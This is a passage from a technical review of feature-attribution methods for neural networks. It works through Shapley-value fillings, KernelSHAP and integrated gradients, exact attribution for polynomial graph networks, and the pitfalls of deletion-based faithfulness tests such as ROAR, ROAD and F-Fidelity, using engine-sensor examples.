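The second term is zero on every real input, so this network behaves like the previous one on real data. Independent filling now gives the sensors scores of 22 and −20, while conditional filling still gives 1 and 1. The large scores are useful for studying a faulty sensor, but they describe normal operation poorly because the sensors never disagree there. They never disagree in the training data either, so making the coefficient 10 smaller would not reduce the prediction error. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the problem with a scatter plot of two features that are correlated but not identical, where part of the evaluation sample lies well outside the training data.

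The right filling therefore depends on the question. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), scores from independent filling helped loan applicants change a model's decision more effectively than scores from conditional filling did. In a biological data set, where the aim was to discover which features truly mattered, conditional filling found more of them when the model was sparse (used few features). But independent filling also found more of them when the model spread its weight across correlated features, so the choice of model and the choice of filling can partly substitute for each other.

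Crediting an unused input can be useful or misleading. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional filling still gave the index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This would mislead a doctor who wants to know which inputs the model uses. An auditor checking whether a lending model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic might want this behaviour, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) acknowledges. That paper finds serious problems with both fillings, and *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats neither as correct in general. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two in a single decomposition. For a machine with correlated sensors, reporting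 both scores seems sensible, since a sensor with a high conditional score and a zero independent score is probably informative but unused.

### Conditional filling is hard to compute

Independent filling needs only a set of training examples, but conditional filling requires estimating how the missing readings vary given the present ones, for every possible set of present readings. Averaging over the training examples that match the present readings is rarely possible when readings are continuous, because they almost never match exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which may match only the person whose prediction is being explained.

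The method fails when no training window shares even one exact reading with the window under study. Then $v(S)$ equals $f(x)$ for every set except the empty one, so whichever reading comes first in an ordering gets all the credit. Each reading comes first equally often, so all 420 readings in an engine window get the same score, whatever the network computes.

Accepting approximate matches helps, but someone must define "similar", and there may still be few matches when each example has many readings. Chen and colleagues prefer to train a second model, either to generate plausible values for the missing inputs or to predict the first network's output from partial inputs. The scores then also depend on the second model. Its accuracy is hard to check because the true conditional averages are known only for simple synthetic data.

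### What the software computes

An exact calculation for 420 cells needs $2^{420}$ values of $v$, so practical methods sample. One method draws random orderings, adds the inputs one at a time and averages their contributions. KernelSHAP instead samples sets of inputs and fits an additive model, $\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i$, to their values by least squares. It gives each set the weight

$$W(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

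With four inputs, sets of one or three have weight 0.25 and sets of two have weight 0.125. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must match their values exactly. The fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if all the sets are included, but they vary from sample to sample if only some are. An explanation that uses 2,000 sets and 100 background examples needs 200,000 runs of the network.

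Checking completeness does not reveal this sampling error, because the scores from KernelSHAP and from random orderings add up to the right total however few samples they use. A poor numerical estimate of IG, by contrast, usually misses the total. To estimate the sampling error, a user has to repeat the calculation and see how much the scores change. Sampling each set together with its complement reduces the error. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on boosted trees, KernelSHAP with this paired sampling converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, methods that took more samples for the most variable features did better. A sensor window with hundreds of cells is closer to the 280-feature case.

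DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP save time by using the network's internals. DeepSHAP builds on Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which passes the change from a baseline back through the layers. At each rectifier, DeepLIFT's basic rule replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. DeepSHAP averages the result over a background sample. GradientSHAP draws a background example and a random point on the line from it to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the background example. Averaging over many draws gives an estimate of IG averaged over many baselines.

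Neither method gives Shapley values in general. For example, the single rectifier $f = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 for inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. With a baseline of zero, $x_1$ contributes 2 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5, and that of $x_2$ is −0.5. DeepLIFT's basic rule and IG both give 2 and −1 instead. DeepSHAP returns the same scores on every run with the same background, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the difference.

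Grouping the inputs also reduces the work. With one player per sensor, an engine window has only 14 players, and software can evaluate all 16,384 sets. TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks and can score time steps, sensors or selected cells. To shorten a long sequence, it moves back from the latest step, treating all older steps as a single player. Once this older block's score falls below a tolerance, TimeSHAP keeps the block together and scores only the more recent steps separately. This suits networks in which old readings have little effect. However, the block can also score near zero when two old readings push the prediction strongly in opposite directions, and the grouping would then hide their separate effects.

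Grouping also changes the scores. If the output is the product of three readings, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero, each reading gets one third. Merging two of them into one player gives each of the two players one half, so the pair's credit falls from two thirds to one half. A score for "the last ten cycles" may therefore differ from the sum of the scores those cycles would get separately.

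*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) compared TimeSHAP with IG on a forecasting network by replacing the top-ranked time steps with average values. A forecast step passed the test if it changed by at least a minimum amount and by clearly more than in control replacements. On an industrial data set, 99.1% of forecast steps passed with TimeSHAP and 83.8% with IG. On an influenza data set, the rates were 44.4% and 76.1%. TimeSHAP was faster, taking 20 seconds instead of 52 on the industrial data and 159 instead of 232 on the influenza data. The test defines absence as the average value, so it favours rankings that suit that definition.

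### The background sample sets the question

For a linear network with coefficients $\beta_i$, independent filling gives sensor $i$ the Shapley value $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the sensor's average in the background sample. Suppose each extra degree of exhaust temperature lowers the predicted life by half a cycle, and an engine runs 20 degrees above the fleet average. The temperature scores −10 cycles against a background of the whole fleet, and +5 against a background of worn engines that average 30 degrees above the fleet. Both scores are correct because the engine is 20 degrees hotter than the average engine in the fleet and 10 degrees cooler than the average worn engine.

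Chen and colleagues make the same point with a mortality model. If the background is older men, the question becomes why this man's risk differs from that of other older men. A caption that reads only "SHAP values" doesn't identify the comparison group.

A small background also adds error. If temperatures in the fleet have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, the average of 100 random engines has a standard error of 1.5 degrees, which shifts the temperature's score by about 0.75 cycles. Sampling more sets of inputs does not reduce this error. When there are few background examples, Chen and colleagues suggest choosing them by clustering so that they cover the data better.

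### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found classifiers for which exact Shapley values score irrelevant features higher than relevant ones, even when the inputs are independent. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take.

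*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs, where all four combinations are equally likely. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, so it is relevant and the second is irrelevant.

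The average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when the first is known (with or without the second), and 1.25 when only the second is known. The first input therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, which averages to a Shapley value of 0. The second adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. So the relevant input scores zero, and only the irrelevant one has a nonzero score. Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with the same problem, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no inputs.

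The example's arithmetic is right, but the result can be read in two ways. Shapley values divide up the 0.25 by which this output exceeds the average, and the second input does raise the expected output when the first is unknown. Relevance, in contrast, concerns what could change this particular prediction. The first input's zero is an average of +0.25 and −0.25, and it can still be considered a correct share of the difference from the average output. The criticism does apply to the common habit of reading a zero as "this input did not matter".

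*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with this fault exist for arbitrary numbers of variables, but leaves open how they are distributed. The same researchers have changed their view of the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" as a concept. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blamed only the choice of $v$ and proposed alternatives. In their main proposal, $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees the prediction, up to a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The first input in the example above then scores 1 and the second 0. They prove that with this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

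The new scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted life. They also depend on the tolerance, since a set of readings might guarantee the prediction to within ten cycles but not to within one. Computing them is NP-hard even for some kinds of circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. For complex models, the nuSHAP tool checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which may be the training data.

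That shortcut brings back the choice between fillings. For the copied sensor, checking all conceivable inputs gives sensor 1 a value of 1 and sensor 2 a value of 0, because sensor 2's reading alone doesn't determine sensor 1's. Checking only real data gives each sensor 0.5, because every real example in which sensor 2 reads 2 has the same output. The corrected definition removes the conflict with relevance, but a user still has to decide whether to count impossible inputs.

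In the 2026 experiments, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings. The measure averaged 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers and 0.00 on handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the iris data. The disagreement doesn't show which ranking is more faithful, because the two tools measure different things.

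### Models that share a score

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and additive methods can do no better than guessing. A method is complete if its scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_\mu f(X)$, where $\mu$ is the background distribution or a single baseline. It is additive, a property they call linearity, if for any model that is a sum of one-input functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, input $j$ gets the same score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

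The question concerns the model's behaviour when one input $x_j$ moves by at most $\delta$. Two assumptions are necessary:

1. Input $j$ can take values in an interval that extends beyond $x_j \pm \delta$ on both sides, and the background puts some probability inside that interval but outside $x_j \pm \delta$.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that follows a given curve in $x_j$ within $x_j \pm \delta$ and is continuous and piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it.

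Reasonably large rectifier networks satisfy the richness assumption when the curve is piecewise linear. Any rule that uses the attribution to tell apart any two local behaviours, such as "the output rises with $x_j$" and "the output falls with $x_j$", has a worst-case rate of correctly recognising each one. These two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

A model with a single input illustrates the mechanism. Completeness fixes the input's score at $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and two models both have $f(0) = 1$. Near 1, one model follows $f(x) = x$ and the other follows $f(x) = 2 - x$. Both return 1 at the input, so both get a score of zero, even though one is rising there and the other is falling. Changing the function's value at the baseline can produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input.

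The theorem does not cover every attribution method, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It excludes the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes, and conditional filling when sensors are correlated. For $f = x_1$ with a copied sensor $x_2$, conditional filling gives $x_2$ a score even though the part of the model that uses $x_2$ is zero, which violates the linearity property the theorem assumes. This exemption is not an advantage, because it comes from crediting a sensor the model does not use.

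One defence of SHAP is that it is meant to divide the difference between an output and a background output among the features, and the theorem shows only that this division need not predict the effect of a small change. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a trained network might be more regular. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked how well each method predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. IG was generally worse with a baseline at the feature averages than at the minimum, so engine maps that use the average reading as a baseline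 may have the same problem.

Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly, and they also calculate how many runs it needs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs can check ten features for a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is fewer runs than in the KernelSHAP example above.

### Exact scores for a graph network

Better computation can remove the numerical error from these scores. The Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's idea to continuous inputs, equals IG when the path from the baseline is straight. In *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) presented a graph network for which a few gradients give the exact integral.

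Their network, PolyGIN, is a variant of the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN). In each layer, a node adds its neighbours' vectors to a multiple of its own. The result then passes through linear maps and the activation

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2,$$

where $\theta$ is learned, in place of a rectifier. A learned scaling replaces the usual normalisation, which would divide by a quantity that depends on the data. Every step is therefore linear or quadratic, and each layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. After $L$ layers the degree is at most $2^L$, and the gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$.

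Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical rule, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ well-chosen points, so $2^{L-1}$ points suffice for a network with $L$ layers. The experiments used four layers and therefore needed eight points, with which the sum of the scores matched the change in output up to rounding error. Feng and colleagues used 50 points for ordinary IG in their other comparisons. The number needed doubles with each layer, so a ten-layer network would need 512.

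The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On five data sets, PolyGIN was at most 0.9 percentage points below an ordinary GIN, and on one it was 0.7 points above. But the method cannot explain an existing network that uses rectifiers, batch normalisation or attention. It also explains the raw class score rather than the probability that softmax computes from it.

Even when the integral is computed exactly, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose two neighbouring nodes have inputs 2 and 1, and a one-layer network adds them to get $s$ and returns $s + s^2$, which is 12. For either baseline below, one gradient taken halfway along the path gives the exact integral. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 8 and 4. With a baseline of (1, 1), which might be the average node, they are 6 and 0, so the second node's share of the credit falls from a third to none.

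Feng and colleagues use zero features as the baseline. In a molecule whose nodes encode atom type, a node with all-zero features is not an atom of any type, but it keeps its bonds, so the network still computes a vector for it and passes messages through it. When they test the scores, they represent absence differently, by replacing the features of masked nodes with features shuffled from the same graph. A score that is exact for the zero baseline may therefore do well or badly in this test for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the integral.

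## Does deleting the highlighted readings show that the model used them?

The most common check on an attribution map is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and record how the output changes. If the network relied on those inputs, the output should change quickly. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels when they compared IG with occlusion, and Feng and colleagues deleted nodes. A sensor window has no blank cells, so deleting a reading means overwriting it with another value, and the result can depend as much on that value as on the map.

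### Curves for a four-reading signal

Suppose a network takes four vibration readings and returns its confidence that a machine is faulty:

$$f(x) = 0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0x_4.$$

All four readings are 1, so the confidence is 1. A map ranks the readings correctly, from the first to the fourth. Deleting a reading means setting it to 0.

| Readings deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
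| Confidence, most relevant first | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence, least relevant first | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first row of confidences is the deletion curve, and a smaller area under it indicates a better map. The degradation score is the area between the two curves, calculated here as the average gap over the four deletions, which is 0.5. A map that ranked the readings in reverse order would score −0.5, and random rankings would average zero.

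An insertion test starts from the all-zero signal and restores the readings, most relevant first. The confidence goes 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, which is the least-relevant-first row read backwards. Restoring one reading to the all-zero signal gives the same input as deleting the other three from the full signal. So if both tests use the same replacement value, insertion adds no information to a pair of deletion curves.

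Redundant sensors flatten the start of a deletion curve. In the earlier model $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, the output doesn't fall until the second deletion, so a tester who stopped after the first would wrongly conclude that the map had highlighted an irrelevant reading.

### A signal unlike the training data

Now suppose the network also subtracts the size of every jump between neighbouring readings and never returns less than zero:

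$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ 0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 - \sum_i |x_{i+1} - x_i|\Big).$$

If every training signal was nearly flat, the new term stayed close to zero and training would not have corrected it. The confidence for the original signal is still 1. But setting any single reading to 0 creates a jump of at least 1, so both curves drop to zero at the first deletion and the degradation score is 0. The most-relevant-first curve now looks perfect, although deleting the fourth reading would have had the same effect.

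The central objection to deletion tests is that the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of this distribution shift rather than because the deletion removed something the network relied on. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, found that the usual deletion measure is misleading on time series unless the tester also plots a curve for deleting the low-ranked readings. This second curve exposes the problem but doesn't solve it, because a degradation score near zero can mean that either the map or the replacement value is bad.

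In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the altered photographs, but the original network could not use it in that form.

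An extreme replacement value can also hide real differences between maps. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, deleted patches of breast scans and measured the area under a transformer's confidence curve, where lower is better. With a replacement value far below anything in the scans, deleting patches in random order scored 0.355, and six sets of attribution maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they excluded the patches from the attention computation, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

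A drop caused by distribution shift is still a real property of the network, and it matters to an engineer studying a failed sensor that reports zero. But the drop is hard to interpret as evidence of what the network relied on while the sensor was working.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the mismatch by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test example, overwrites the top-ranked share of inputs in each example, and trains a new network from scratch. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the attribution method scores. This takes a lot of computation, since they trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets. Plain gradients, IG and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Two methods that take the mean square or the variance of gradients across noisy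 copies of the input did far better.

They tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 readings,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four readings carry the label. The interference $\eta$ reaches all 16 through $d$, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise. They then deleted the 12 uninformative readings first, as the worst possible map would. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone. They take this as evidence that retraining is necessary, because only the retrained models exposed the bad ranking.

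But the original model does use those 12 readings. Solving for its least-squares weights gives, very nearly,

$$w \propto a - \frac{a \cdot d}{|d|^2}\, d .$$

For a reading with $a_j = 0$, the weight is a multiple of $d_j$, which is generally not zero. The model uses the 12 readings to estimate the interference and subtract it from the other four, just as an engine network might use the outside air temperature to correct the exhaust temperature. Deleting the 12 readings without retraining ruins this correction, so accuracy falls quickly because the model did use them. The retrained model can cancel the interference using the four remaining readings. ROAR therefore correctly located the label information but misidentified what the original model used.

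Redundancy causes the same discrepancy. If a network uses only one of two identical thermometers, a faithful map highlights that one. After its readings are deleted, the retrained network learns to use the other, accuracy stays the same, and the faithful map scores poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the redundancy problem and that they are evaluating a different network. They suggest deleting increasing shares of the input, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last redundant copy has gone. They also argue that if accuracy drops, the original network very likely used the deleted inputs.

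*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the inputs are two independent coin flips and the label is the first flip. Suppose a poor network relies on the second coin. A faithful map highlights that coin, and after it is deleted, the retrained network can still predict the label perfectly from the first. A map that always highlights the first coin doesn't depend on the original network at all, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score because deleting that coin reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy.

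They found a related bias on real photographs. Applying a Gaussian blur to the attribution maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. The shape of the deleted region explains much of this. On bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate with a random half of the pixels deleted, but 28% accurate with one random rectangle of the same area deleted. When the deleted pixels are scattered, a network can reconstruct the picture from their neighbours. Sensor readings usually resemble the readings just before and after them, so ROAR would probably also favour maps that are smooth over time.

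*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* deletes the readings that a heatmap highlights and measures how much accuracy a committee of independently trained classifiers loses. This may help someone find the informative parts of a signal, but a map can score highly if those classifiers rely on the highlighted readings, even if the original network does not.

### Filling the gap less visibly

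*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes another weakness of retraining, called class information leakage. Suppose a map highlights late cycles for worn engines and early cycles for healthy ones. Once those readings are set to zero, the position of the zeros reveals the class, so a retrained network can stay accurate without any of the original evidence.

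The paper's remedy is to make deleted pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise. Even a network trained to spot the replacements makes many mistakes. With this change, the rankings of eight attribution methods on small photographs agreed well enough with and without retraining that the paper drops the retraining step. The resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore measures the original network rather than a retrained one.

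However, filling in deleted values can restore the evidence. If an exhaust temperature reads 600, 602 and 604 degrees over three cycles, deleting the middle reading and averaging its neighbours restores 602. The output barely changes, even if the network relies heavily on that reading. For smooth signals, ROAD therefore tests what information a reading adds beyond its neighbours. Deleting a longer stretch helps only if the stretch contains more than a straight trend. Filling in values also does not remove the preference for smooth maps, since blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

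### Training the network to expect gaps

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) train the network on partly deleted signals before computing any heatmaps. In each training batch, they replace blocks of one to seven consecutive time steps with random normal values, up to 80% of the signal in total. The later test deletes readings by replacing them with the same kind of noise, so the network has already encountered such deletions. They object to ROAR because a network trained on altered data need not use the same time steps as the original network.

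The measure is the fractional drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged as more and more readings are deleted. For a transformer on synthetic signals, the average drop was 0.943 when a sampling estimate of Shapley values set the order of deletion, 0.929 with integrated gradients and 0.407 with a random order. KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, scored only 0.362, probably because of sampling error.

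Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful, which an ordinary deletion curve can't show because it uses only their order. For all six methods, a time step with 10% of the total score did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction, so they recommend treating the scores as a ranking.

Their view that the distribution shift is solved seems too strong. Random blocks contain the same type of noise as the deletions, but in different locations. In an engine window of 420 cells with ten relevant ones, a random mask of 42 separate cells would cover all ten about three times in 100 billion. A good attribution map deletes exactly those ten, so the network still receives a combination of deletions that almost certainly did not occur in its training.

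Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, address this partly by deleting a random part of the highlighted region. They take an existing network, fine-tune a copy with random masks that cover up to a share $\beta$ of the input, and run the test on the copy. If the explanation consists of the top $s$ of $N$ cells and the tester wants to delete a fraction $\alpha$ of them, the test actually deletes the fraction

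$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta N}{s}\right).$$

With 420 cells, $\beta = 0.1$, $s = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 42 deletions instead of 50. The test compares the fine-tuned copy's accuracy before and after the deletions. All the attribution methods share this copy, so no method's masks can leak the label during training, and the test takes far less compute than ROAR.

Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to good maps and testing whether the scores fell as the noise increased. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests on images, text and time series. This is useful evidence, but noise also makes a map more scattered, so a test that merely gave smoother maps higher scores might also pass.

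The network under test is again different from the original. Random masking trains a network to work with missing readings, which it can do by using both thermometers instead of one, so the fine-tuned copy may rely on inputs that the original did not use. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes that people use and explain the fine-tuned model itself. It fine-tunes a language model with masked words and reports no loss of performance on 16 data sets. This approach would also work for the networks of Turbé and colleagues if the mask-trained network is the one in service, but it does not help someone who has to explain a network that is already running.

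### The replacement value picks the winner

For such a network, researchers usually choose a replacement value and accept some distribution shift. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tried 16 replacement strategies on three public data sets. In one of these, FordA, each recording has 500 engine-sensor readings, and the task is to detect a symptom. Some strategies replaced single readings, and others replaced segments of 50. Schlegel and Keim deleted progressively more of each recording, up to three quarters, and counted how many of the 3,601 predictions eventually changed class.

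| Replacement | Gradient | IG | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, single readings | 1,744 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| Data set maximum, single readings | 1,743 | 1,743 | 1,624 | 1,743 |
| Zero, segments | 1,743 | 1,789 | 1,807 | 1,743 |
| Inverted signal, segments | 1,823 | 1,745 | 1,628 | 1,852 |
| Far below the normal range, segments | 2,088 | 1,768 | 1,639 | 2,049 |

Occlusion ranks first when the deleted readings are replaced with zeros, but last with every other replacement in the table. Schlegel and Keim conclude that one replacement strategy is not enough to compare attribution methods.

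With single readings, every method except occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions under all nine strategies, from zeros to values far outside the normal range. A likely reason is that the network assigns any heavily altered recording to one class. If so, predictions for recordings from the other class would eventually change whatever the order of deletion, and the count would be weak evidence about the maps. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, also found that deletion results differed between classes.

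Occlusion's success with zeros is partly circular. If the deletion test uses the same baseline as the occlusion map and deletes one reading at a time, its first step repeats the calculation that produced the map. No other method can cause a larger first drop, because the occlusion map already ranks first the reading whose deletion causes the largest drop. Redundant readings can make the ranking less accurate for later steps, but the early part of the curve often determines which method scores best. GRAIL's faithfulness score may have a similar cause, since it was high only when the test generated replacements the way GRAIL does.

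### A score that combines many replacements

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, combined 23 replacement strategies with 12 attribution methods, five types of network and five single-sensor data sets. Their Consistency-Magnitude Index (CMI) has two parts. Magnitude is a degradation score that gives more weight to the first deletions. In the four-reading example, the weights fall from 0.512 after the first deletion to 0.008 after the last, and dividing by the largest possible total gives a score of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Consistency is the share of signals with a positive score minus the share with a negative one.

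The CMI is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of these two numbers, or zero if their signs disagree. If every signal behaved like the example, the CMI would be 0.79. It would also be 0.79 for a map that always ranked the readings backwards. Šimić and colleagues accept this because a user can reverse such a map, but the user has to check the signs to know that it needs reversing.

No replacement for the deleted readings was best in every case. On one set of fetal heart recordings, copying the preceding segment gave the highest CMI for one convolutional network, zeros did for another, and partly random values did for a simple fully connected network. The best choice depends on both the data and what the network has learned. As defaults, Šimić and colleagues suggest zeros, the signal's mean, and a filter that responds to sharp changes.

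They combine the rankings of attribution methods into one by averaging each method's rank over all replacements, weighting each replacement by the square of the best CMI that any method achieved with it. In their worked example, the best CMI is 0.451 with the mean and 0.049 with random noise, so the mean counts about 84 times as much. This weighting gives little influence to replacements that destroy every signal, but it also favors replacements that suit at least one of the tested methods.

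Feature ablation, which is occlusion applied to single time steps, came first for four of the five types of network. In the software used for the study, it replaces readings with zeros by default. Replacing readings with zeros or with the signal's mean gave identical CMI values in the reported comparisons, presumably because the signals average zero, so feature ablation's replacement was in effect counted twice among the three defaults. This overlap between the method and the test can't explain the whole result, because on FordA feature ablation also came first when the test repeated the last value before the deleted segment, with a CMI of 0.451 against 0.336 for DeepLIFT, the runner-up.

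Segment length mattered less than the replacement value. Lengthening the segments from 2.5% to 10% of the signal lowered most scores but changed few ranks. The main exception was Grad-CAM, which overtook feature ablation on convolutional networks. A test with long segments averages the heatmap values within each segment, which changes a blurred map little but can erase a narrow peak.

The choice of output measure can matter more. Suppose a classifier's raw score is 9.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999, and three readings each contribute 4 to that score. Deleting them one after another lowers the raw score by 4 each time, but lowers the probability by 0.005, then 0.226, then 0.711. Only the third deletion changes the predicted class, so a measure that counts class changes would not include the first two. A score that emphasises the first deletions, as the CMI does, would be poor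 for a heatmap that highlights these readings if it were calculated from probabilities.

Such choices may explain why the studies disagree about KernelSHAP. Schlegel and Keim rated it the best of the methods they tested, Šimić and colleagues advised against it, and Turbé and colleagues found it only slightly better than random order on FordA. Schlegel and Keim's result is the weakest evidence of the three because they counted class changes and did not include a random order for comparison.

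### Thirty sales forecasts

A deletion test should at least compare the attribution order with a random order, but a method can beat random deletion on average and still fail on many individual predictions. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) tested a convolutional network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. Kechyn drew 30 of 174,685 shop and product combinations at random, deleted inputs in order of attributed importance, and compared the change in the forecast with the change under random deletion. The average gap between the curves favoured the attribution order, at 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, and both results held with five different background samples.

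Kechyn's proposed method reveals groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or the promotions, in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. These contributions always add up to the forecast, but they depend on the order. The scores that passed the deletion test appear to be SHAP scores instead, because the test ranks individual inputs and draws a random SHAP background.

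Random order is also a weak baseline here, as it was for the skeleton maps. A ranking that always put the most recent days first might also beat it, and Kechyn does not report that control.

The gap varied widely from series to series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, each at least as large as the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, attribution order would do no better than random for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across many series, but warns that individual series can differ substantially from the average. To check the explanation of one surprising forecast, a shop manager would have to run the test on that forecast.

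## What does it mean to remove part of a graph?

A tester can remove an edge from a graph and run the network on what is left, without choosing the replacement value that a deleted reading in a sensor window needs. The result still depends on how the tester removes the edge, because removing one edge can change the weight that the network gives to the others.

### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

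Most methods for graph networks explain a prediction with a subgraph $S$, usually made up of the edges with the highest scores. Researchers commonly test it with two measures:

$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(S).$$

Here $G$ is the whole graph, $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the explanation $S$, and $f$ is the probability the network assigns to the class it originally predicted. Fid+ is the effect of removing the explanation, so a high value suggests that the explanation was necessary for the prediction. Fid− is the effect of keeping only the explanation, so a value near zero suggests that it was sufficient. Both measures are averaged over many graphs.

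Suppose three neighbours send messages that add 2, 1 and −2 to a node's raw score, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. The raw score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. If the explanation consists of the edges from the first two neighbours, removing them lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so Fid+ is 0.61. Keeping only those edges raises the score to 3 and the probability to 0.95, so Fid− is −0.22.

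Papers disagree about whether −0.22 is a good result. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* keeps the sign and treats lower values as better, so this explanation ranks above one that preserves the probability exactly. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, take the absolute value, so the same result counts as an error of 0.22. The absolute value seems closer to faithfulness, because an explanation that makes the network more confident has left out evidence against the prediction. The choice also affects combined scores, such as the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid− that Li and colleagues describe. In this example, that score is about 0.8 with the signed value and about 0.7 with the absolute value.

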